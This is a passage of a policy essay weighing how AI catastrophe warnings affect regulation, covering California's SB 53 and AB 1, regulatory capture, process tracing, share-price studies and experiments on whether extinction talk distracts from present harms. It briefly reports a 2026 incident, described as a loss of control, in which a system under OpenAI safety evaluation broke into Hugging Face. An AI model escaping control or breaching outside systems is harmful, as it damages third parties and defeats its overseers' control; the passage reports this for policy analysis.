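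Mowshowitz thinks AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". He also supports SB 27, a more aggressive bill that would limit the computing power companies use for AI research, though he says he would not have backed such a bill a year earlier. He says the limits of acceptable policy have been "overcome by events". This slightly weakens the case for crediting the warnings, since it suggests that a break-in did more in one summer than open letters did in three years. The warnings may still have determined how legislators responded to the break-in, because they meant that an explanation and people with draft clauses were already available. We can't tell from one case how much credit each deserves.

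Starting with a weak law also caused delays. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argues that under SB 1047 California could already have been setting up mandatory audits, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the veto set state policy back about two years. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That may be right, but he wrote the bill, and nobody can now test the claim.

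### Why present harms might benefit

Catastrophic risks and present harms need the same oversight tools, although critics who call the warnings a diversion treat the two as rivals for attention. An evaluator based at OpenAI could check both whether a model helps people make pathogens and how it talks to a suicidal teenager. An incident register can take reports of either problem, provided that someone has a duty to report them and is penalized for failing to do so. Anderljung and colleagues expected rules for frontier models to "complement and bolster" work on the risks of current systems, and said that most of their proposed standards would suit ordinary models too.

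The Hugging Face break-in belongs to both categories because it was a loss of control that had a victim. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and that it would probably lead to an indictment or sanctions. SB 53 also had a mixed group of sponsors, with Encode and the Secure AI Project working alongside Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and economic power.

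This argument is persuasive about tools but less so about legal mandates. A state office that receives reports only of deaths, injuries and catastrophes won't receive reports about a chatbot that gives worse financial advice to women. Legislators can widen an existing office's remit more easily than they can create a new office, but they still have to vote to do it.

### What early advocates said about capture

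*Frontier AI Regulation* makes market critics suspicious because its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it suggested that governments might eventually require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one. But its authors raised the danger of regulatory capture themselves. They wrote that regulators need expertise found mostly in private companies, so the resulting rules may lean towards "pro-industry positions, to the detriment of society", and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences.

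Their first remedy was for governments to hire people who understand AI. They also suggested:

- involving many different interest groups in writing the rules
- relying on independent experts and reassessing the rules regularly
- making officials wait before they take jobs at companies they have regulated
- rotating staff between posts in the regulator

To protect smaller developers, they wanted subsidies for compliance costs, and licences only for the most dangerous activities and only if other approaches proved inadequate. Governments would also need the power to stop dominant companies from abusing their position.

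SB 53 contains two measures like these. It places lighter duties on developers with revenue below $500 million, and it sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. The waiting-period rule looks less adequate now, because it covers only former officials and much of the expertise is outside government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Neither move shows that anyone slanted the report, but the rule would not have applied to work at a think tank.

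None of these safeguards would deal with campaign money either. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that Wiener's campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that gets substantial funding from Anthropic. Wiener says the group supported him because he was the first American lawmaker to introduce and pass AI regulation. That is plausible, but we would expect a captured politician to say the same. His policy proposals are better evidence of whether he is captured. Lotz's *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (2026) reports that in December he told an audience that Congress should limit the computing power companies use for research and training, and that "We also need a real regulator". Such a limit would directly restrict Anthropic.

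### Ceilings and disclosure without consequences

A weak first law can also keep stronger ones from passing, because politicians can say that they have already dealt with the problem. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the question left out his signing of SB 53, though she added that SB 53 was "designed to be updated". A first law can also forbid stronger ones. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and Congress could do the same to the states. Wiener, the author of SB 53, opposes broad federal preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) because he considers states laboratories for policy, although his law prevents cities from playing that role.

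Companies can also bargain over the first law while it is still a bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators made late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept assessments of models in internal use confidential. Most of these changes weaken the written record that the case for disclosure depends on, because fewer people can safely report a problem and the public sees less of what the state receives.

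California's first law has not yet proved to be the limit of regulation there, since a serious attempt to strengthen it came within 15 months. But it took a public break-in to prompt that attempt, and AB 1 is still only a bill.

The break-in was also the first big test of disclosure, and the law contributed very little because SB 53 excludes incidents that happen during a safety evaluation, which is what OpenAI was running. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public learned what happened mainly because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish it. OpenAI also invited in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but let them examine only 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. At the company's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well it had investigated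 or fixed the failure, so the actor, in Bovens's terms, limited what the forum could ask.

AB 1 would require a report within 24 hours, but the speed helps only if someone can act on the report. The evaluators and the emergency orders would matter more, and the late changes to SB 53 suggest that companies will negotiate to weaken them.

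## The view that the warnings change little, and how to tell the three views apart

On 3 November 2026, American towns and counties voted in 41 contests about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opponents of development won 40 of them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). People complained about electricity bills, water use and the environment, and in focus groups some called the buildings "soulless".

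On the *little-effect view*, AI developers come under pressure the way powerful companies normally do. Something breaks or gets expensive, voters get angry, a political party sees an advantage, and somebody sues. Developers would face much the same rules and lawsuits if nobody warned of catastrophe.

Few writers fully hold this view. The closest is probably Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once an issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to whatever they were already campaigning about. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, for example, took up AI safety, but Leicht thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because doing so fits its older case against corporations. Safety advocates introduced them to the topic earlier and influenced how they talk about it. Leicht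 gives their bill almost no chance of passing, with or without the advocates' help.

If this view is right, inflation and unemployment should predict AI policy better than the quality of the warnings does. Politicians might judge safety rules by their effect on employment, as Leicht suggests in *AI & Jobs*. But Leicht doesn't think advocates are powerless. *Seductive Salience* recommends working out precise proposals quietly, before an issue gets wide public attention, so the criticism is mainly of public campaigning.

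Talking about extinction seems to be a poor way to rouse the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites a survey in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while advocates were talking more about extinction. However, a state bill needs the votes of only a few dozen legislators, and warnings could persuade them even if most voters are unmoved.

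### What the 2026 elections show

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Garekar's *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (2026) describes an advertisement Paige Cognetti ran in Pennsylvania about big companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up". Cognetti's Republican opponent lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) lists 15 defeated House Republicans and classes 13 of them as strong supporters of AI. But Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres, and they were having a bad election for other reasons too. To learn anything from the figure, we would need to know how many supporters of AI kept their seats in similar districts.

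Polling by Brent Buchanan, whose firm works for Republicans, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Leicht had predicted in August, in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, that politicians would study the polls after the midterms and decide they had to do something in 2027. If the warnings do change little, we would expect what politicians do to address jobs and electricity more than extinction.

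These results have two problems as evidence for the view. First, the warnings may have contributed to the anger that is supposed to have made them unnecessary. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said public warnings from AI executives about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. Second, a county that refuses a data centre isn't holding a developer accountable in Bovens's sense, because it doesn't ask the owner to explain anything about its models.

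The years before 2023 provide a cleaner test, because states were already regulating AI. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied laws and votes from 2018 to 2022 and found that states were more likely to adopt AI policies under Democratic control and less likely when unemployment or inflation was high. The economic result counts against Leicht's expectation that hard times will produce a crackdown, although few voters then blamed AI for lost jobs. The result on party control is uncertain, because Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, summarise the same paper as finding that control by one party did not explain adoption.

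Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators and followed four regulatory bills. They conclude that early bills attracted both parties because sponsors could tie AI to whichever existing policy area was least divisive. Sponsors could do this without talking about extinction, but the early laws dealt with matters such as hiring, insurance and self-driving cars, so they are weak evidence of what it takes to pass a law on mass casualties.

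### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon's account of how laws get made fits the little-effect view quite well. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less separately. In one, people come to see some condition as a problem. In another, specialists develop proposals, often for years and with little notice. The third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and the balance of power between parties. Policy changes when the three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window.

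California's AB 1 is a fairly good example, since the Hugging Face break-in created an opportunity for proposals that campaigners already had. On this account, a warning made when there is no such opportunity has no visible effect, however accurate it is.

But the same account is consistent with the warnings mattering a great deal, since they may be why specialists started drafting and why officials saw the break-in as more than an embarrassing bug. Kingdon's model explains why change comes suddenly, but not which cause mattered most.

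### What each view predicts

The table lists the diversion critics and the market critics separately because they expect opposite kinds of law. The *oversight view* is that the warnings lead to stricter rules. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least two of the four positions share.

| | Diversion critics | Market critics | Oversight view | Little-effect view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which duties survive into law | Weak disclosure duties about catastrophe* | Expensive tests, audits or licences | Weak disclosure duties at first*, then audits and powers to order changes | Weak disclosure duties about catastrophe*, and firmer duties on whatever voters are angry about |
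| Who is covered | Only the largest developers* | Smaller rivals and open-source developers as well | Only the largest developers* | Whichever businesses people complain about |
| What large companies spend money to defeat | Bills on present harms, but not bills on catastrophe | Exemptions for smaller rivals | Catastrophe bills with real penalties* | Any bill that costs them money, including catastrophe bills with real penalties* |
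| Who pays in court | Very few developers | Small firms that could not afford to comply | Developers under older laws at first*, then developers who broke their own safety plans | Developers under older laws*, in cases that owe nothing to the warnings |

Much of the evidence cited in this debate is inconclusive. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), for instance, observes that "guardrails" against the riskiest actors left ordinary commercial activity within them largely unchecked. A diversion critic would expect that, but so would someone who thinks the warnings were too weak to achieve more. A big company's opposition to a strict safety bill counts against both groups of critics, but it can't show whether the warnings made the bill possible.

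The predictions without asterisks are more useful. If a market leader lobbied against an exemption for start-ups, that would be strong evidence for the market critics. A judgment ordering a developer to pay damages for ignoring its published safety plan would support the oversight view, particularly if the victim would have lost the case without the plan.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists often use *process tracing* to explain a single event, which means looking closely at the sequence of events for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals don't. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) teaches the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone appears to have murdered a racehorse trainer named Straker.

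An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to stay in contention. Holmes could more or less have dropped one suspect, Simpson, if he had not carried a possible murder weapon, but his heavy stick did not prove his guilt, since plenty of innocent people carry them. Finding a *smoking gun* strongly supports an explanation, while failing to find one does it little harm. A stable boy had eaten curried mutton laced with opium, and a maid had brought the dish from Straker's house, which showed that the plot began in Straker's own household. Collier also describes weak clues, called straws in the wind, and doubly decisive tests, which confirm one explanation and eliminate the others. Single tests that do both are rare in social science.

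The oversight view can be right only if legislators knew about the warnings when they wrote the law. California's legislators did, since their staff cited the warnings. This is only weak evidence for the view, because staff can also cite experts to justify a bill that its sponsor wanted for other reasons.

Timing is a bigger problem for the little-effect view. If incidents and grievances produce laws, an incident should come first. But California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in in 2026. A defender of the view could reply that the governor vetoed SB 1047 and lobbying weakened SB 53, so the warnings produced little of value until something went wrong. The reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it partly concedes the point by accepting that warnings produce weak laws, which is close to what the diversion critics believe.

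Very strong evidence for the market critics' view might be an email in which a leading developer's lobbyist asks for an audit rule because a named rival could not afford it. For the oversight view, it might be a series of drafts in which a legislator adds a penalty after hearing from a researcher who fears catastrophe, and keeps it when companies object.

### A worked example

Suppose a large developer opposes a bill that would make it pay for catastrophic damage. A year later it supports a bill that would only make it publish a safety plan. How much should this sway an undecided reader?

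We can work this out with Bayes' theorem. Bennett (2014) explains in *Process Tracing with Bayes* that we need a starting probability for each explanation and the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. The reader multiplies these two numbers for each position, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The percentages below are invented, and they treat the four positions as if exactly one could be true.

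| Position | Starting probability | Chance of this behaviour if the position is right | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion critics | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| Market critics | 25% | 20% | 12% |
| Oversight view | 25% | 50% | 29% |
| Little-effect view | 25% | 40% | 24% |

For the diversion critics, 25% of 60% is 15%. The four products add up to 42.5%, and 15 divided by 42.5 is about 35%.

The reasons for the middle column matter more than the exact figures. Diversion critics expect a company to welcome a weak law that keeps a strong one away, so their view has the highest number. Market critics should expect the leader to support the costly bill, since its rivals would suffer more, though they could reply that even the leader would fear unlimited liability. The oversight view makes the behaviour fairly likely, because a company facing a strict bill may settle for a mild one. The little-effect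 view implies that companies resist any expense, but it gives no particular reason for them to endorse the second bill.

The evidence should therefore change the reader's probabilities only a little, except that the market critics' view becomes much less likely. If we thought the behaviour equally likely under the diversion critics' view and the oversight view, at 50% each, both views would end up at 31%. The little-effect view loses one percentage point even though the evidence fits it reasonably well, because the evidence fits two of the other views better.

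Journalists might also obtain a memo in which the company plans to talk about extinction so that lawmakers will leave its chatbot alone. Suppose the chance of this is 20% if the diversion critics are right and 2% otherwise. Finding such a memo would then raise the probability that the critics are right from 35% to about 85%. Not finding one would lower it only to about 31%, because companies rarely write such plans down and journalists rarely obtain the ones that exist.

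Bennett admits that probabilities in social science often begin as subjective guesses. Writing them down still helps, because two people who disagree can see whether they differ about the evidence or only about their starting probabilities. Bennett also points out that a piece of evidence adds nothing if another piece wholly determines it. If ten companies oppose a bill because they all follow the same trade association, their opposition is hardly better evidence than one company's.

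The weakest part of this comparison is the assumption that only one of the three views is true. In a 2019 addendum, Collier stresses that rival explanations need not exclude each other. The warnings could have produced a useful disclosure law in California and distracted lawmakers elsewhere. They could also help and hinder equally, which would look like no effect overall.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

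Since nobody can observe 2023 without the open letters, researchers usually compare places instead, as Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) do in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*. They looked at 386 state bills and found that 39% of those on governance structures had passed, against 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. Bills to protect individuals passed least often. They link whether bills passed to conditions such as the governor's party, income and local industry, though their explanations for these links are partly speculation.

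Such comparisons can't test the little-effect view, though their results seem to support it. Legislators in all 50 states could hear the same national warnings, and a comparison between states can't detect the effect of something that is the same in every state, however large that effect is. It might detect the effect of local campaigning, which did vary.

Counting laws can also mislead, since a state could pass a dozen laws about its own agencies' use of AI without regulating any developer. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) quotes a figure that 81% of the AI laws states enacted in 2025 put no mandates on private AI companies, but argues that such claims need more context.

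Several causes were also acting at once. The break-in, the September warnings from company insiders and the midterm elections all came in the few months before AB 1. They also affect each other. A frightening incident prompts new warnings, and older warnings lead people to interpret a break-in as a loss of control. More capable models probably increase both the warnings and the demand for rules, so the two could rise together even if neither influenced the other.

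Private lobbying also limits the evidence, because a company can praise a bill in public and then ask for its penalties to be removed in a meeting that leaves no record. The available evidence is skewed, since companies have the most reason to hide their most revealing requests.

Finally, the laws are very new. SB 53 became law about 14 months ago, and serious lawsuits can take years. For now, almost any money developers pay will be under older laws, whether the oversight view or the little-effect view is right. If that is still true in ten years, the oversight view will look much weaker.

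### Share prices and new competitors

Investors lose money if they misjudge who gains from a law, so share prices offer evidence that depends less on what companies choose to say. An *event study* starts by estimating how a company's shares normally move with the market. Suppose they usually rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. On the day a legislature passes an AI bill, the market rises 1% but the shares fall 2%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, which here is −2% − 1.5% = −3.5%.

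If the market critics are right, leading developers should have positive abnormal returns when a costly safety bill advances, and their smaller rivals should have negative ones. If the oversight view is right, the leaders' abnormal returns should be negative when such a bill advances. Diversion critics would expect the leaders to gain when legislators replace a strong bill with a weak one.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, applied the method to the EU's April 2021 proposal for its AI Act. Companies that combined a deep presence in the EU with fast hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns. The paper attributes this to experience with European regulators, which helps a company cope with new rules. The finding supports part of the market critics' case, because a regulation did seem to favour some companies over others. But company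 size and lobbying did not explain the gain. The proposal also came two years before the warnings of 2023, so any advantage it created did not depend on them.

Another study looked at Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. According to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of work by Bertomeu and colleagues, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. This measures what businesses lose when they can't use a model, and is weak evidence about which developers a safety law would favour. The ban fits the little-effect view fairly well, since Italy's data protection authority imposed it to enforce privacy law.

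There seems to be no published event study of the American laws on frontier models. One obstacle is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when California's legislature passed SB 1047 and SB 53. Google and Meta did, but they earn most of their money from advertising, which would make any effect on their share prices harder to detect. Researchers could use the share prices of chip suppliers and large investors instead, though these would be rougher measures.

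The method also has general weaknesses. *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) notes that an abnormal return does not show that the event caused it, and other news may have come out that day. If investors already expected a bill to pass, the price will have moved earlier. Shen (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* that uncertainty about AI regulation exposes companies to political risk, for which investors want higher returns. A company's shares might therefore rise after a costly law passes because investors are relieved to know the rules.

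A study of market entry would test the market critics' claim more directly, but none seems to have been published either. Researchers could count the companies that start training large models each year, and record how much money they raise and whether they publish their models. They could then compare companies just above and just below a law's revenue or computing threshold, before and after the law took effect. If the market critics are right, companies should grow more slowly as they approach the threshold, and some should deliberately stay just under it.

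This would be difficult because there are so few companies at the frontier that a single bankruptcy could look like a trend. Nearly all of them want Californian customers, so few would be outside the law and available for comparison. Newcomers might also give up because computing power costs billions of dollars, whether or not there was a safety law. Open-source developers may make a better test, because there are more of them and some could keep working on models below the threshold while others went above it.

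## Evidence on whether extinction warnings reduce attention to present harms

Critics claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply. At first, people mostly asserted or denied the diversion claim without checking it.

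Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from press articles and blog posts. With their premises renumbered, it goes roughly like this:

1. Warnings of extinction increase hype about AI and investment in it.
2. They let technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation.
3. They lead AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
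4. They lead politicians to propose laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.
5. If the warnings do all this, they distract people from the harm AI causes today.

If all five premises are true, the warnings do distract people. Swoboda and colleagues think most of the premises lack support. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper isn't a neutral source, but readers can judge its reasons for themselves.

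Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about AI than the idea that warnings attracted investors. AI executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in policy on their industries, even though they usually played down the risks. This suggests that executives' influence comes mainly from money and position, though warnings could still have added to it.

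The paper's evidence on companies and politicians is more dated. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future, and pointed out that Google's chief executive had called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and taken the feature offline. Since then, Amodei has published several long essays about future dangers. They also cited Governor Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. Three states have now passed laws on catastrophic risk, while continuing to pass other AI laws.

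The last premise assumes that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, but they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", which leaves open whether it is true.

### Three experiments on the public

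Hoes and Gilardi ran the best direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They conducted three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part in more than one.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences between groups would come from the subject rather than the writing.

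Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this might mix up two questions, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third asked all three questions.

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. Their rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect on their ratings of present harms.

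| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about extinction | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
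| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

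Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly different from zero. The other is a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which the distraction argument predicts but which narrowly misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The drop didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants. That experiment's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a drop of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

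The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the more careful claim that debate about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. Gilardi said there that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. Their ratings of likelihood support this, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

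The experiments also have limits that more participants wouldn't fix. People read five headlines once, whereas the real warnings have gone on for years. The control group read nothing, so some of the increase in concern may come from reading anything alarming about AI. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The researchers balanced them by gender and ideology but didn't draw a random sample of either country.

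The biggest limitation is that someone can rate extinction, deepfakes and job losses all ten out of ten without having to choose between them. The first two experiments also asked people to rank risks and measured whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article reports effects only on the ratings.

### What people said after the September warnings

The warnings from company insiders in September 2026 provided a rougher test outside the laboratory. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives was 53%, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. If the warnings had distracted people from everyday harms,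 that share might have fallen. However, this is only one question, and other news could have pushed the share up.

Respondents also didn't seem to treat the warnings as a reason to trust the people giving them. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. This is some evidence against the theory that frightening the public helps companies regulate themselves.

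In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from the same month, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Many people evidently worry about both control and jobs, although the poll, like the experiments, let respondents rate every issue as important.

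When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing so. The question doesn't separate present from catastrophic harm very well, because "people using AI" covers both a voice-cloning scam and a biological weapon.

Older polls show the same coexistence over a longer period. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The rise came as ChatGPT spread and the open letters appeared, so we can't tell how much either contributed. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that by June 2026, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Worry about jobs grew while the warnings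 continued, although it might have grown faster without them.

National averages can also hide differences between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could hear the same warnings, so politics probably affects how people respond to them. An experiment that reports only the average effect could miss a change in one group if an opposite change in another group offsets it.

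Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can (37% did in Pew's), which leaves fewer at either end. The gap between worrying about AI and treating it as a priority is larger still. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up 25% of the sample, or more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

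If people who think extinction is likely give it so little thought, it probably isn't distracting them much from present harms. This weakens the distraction argument as it applies to the public.

### Messages meant to move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which jobs and children ranked highest and extinction lowest, did force participants to choose between messages. In October 2025 the researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each American participant saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times in all.

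The scores are relative, so last place means only that people found the other messages stronger, and talk of extinction may still have an effect. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could change the average considerably. Without a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, the mental health theme would have averaged zero instead of a negative score. Better messages about extinction might have scored higher too. Finding a message compelling in a survey is also easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of losing one as a political matter, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

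The researchers wanted to find out how to mobilise the public. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, whose *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) described the public as "ready to mobilize" on AI. They believe the extinction risk is real and want to build support for reducing it by talking about everyday harms. So they had no obvious wish to play down that risk, but the result does suit their strategy.

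A second test supports the same conclusion. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. Social Change Lab's funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, shows that this group, too, wanted results campaigners could use.

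The Seismic Foundation's own surveys are harder to interpret. In June 2025 it polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). The forum post that reported a two-year fall in concern about losing control, from 67% to 36%, credits this survey. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which uses the same survey, says such concern was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. One round of polling can't show a two-year trend, so the 67% probably comes from an earlier poll, perhaps with a different question. The apparent fall is weak evidence until the wording of the two questions is published and can be compared.

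The paper's Google search data are more useful on this question. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. After more than two years of extinction warnings, the public still paid attention to a present harm. The deaths seem to have raised more interest in regulation than the warnings had.

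### Legislators, editors and funders

Even a perfect experiment on the public wouldn't settle whether extinction warnings reduce attention to present harms, because the people who decide what to regulate, report or fund face trade-offs that survey respondents don't. A committee chair with time for only one AI hearing in a month has to choose its topic. An editor has limited space on the front page, and a foundation that gives $5 million to a biosecurity project can't give the same money to a group that investigates biased hiring software. These decision-makers are also few, and a warning could change what a dozen senators do even if it had no effect on ten thousand survey respondents.

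*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings simply distract individuals, but does not settle how the warnings affect agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan drew the same distinction after the experiments appeared, and admitted having been wrong about distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Narayanan's view that the distraction theory has held for neither individuals nor advocacy coalitions, and that campaigners on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other's work while mostly refusing to cooperate. In the same post, Mowshowitz argues that campaigns about present harms have instead hurt warnings of extinction. He thinks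 officials in the Trump administration came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns about bias, which made them less willing to listen to those warnings. A reader objected that the experiments might hold only for people with a passing interest in AI, since committed members of each camp are often dismissive of the other. If so, the findings would not apply to the committed people who write the briefings that legislators read.

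Extinction warnings don't necessarily take attention away from present harms, even though attention is limited. A hearing on rogue AI might replace one on cryptocurrency as easily as one on biased software.

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis that looked at policy, web searches and grants for signs that extinction warnings compete with present harms for attention. Its author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The British government's AI Safety Summit the following month looks more like distraction, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other processes were already handling present harms, and that an international summit should concentrate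 on global dangers. That is a fair reason, but present harms still got less of the meeting.

The grants are harder to reconcile with the distraction argument. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also increased its yearly funding for the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. However, foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these commitments might not yet reflect a change in priorities.

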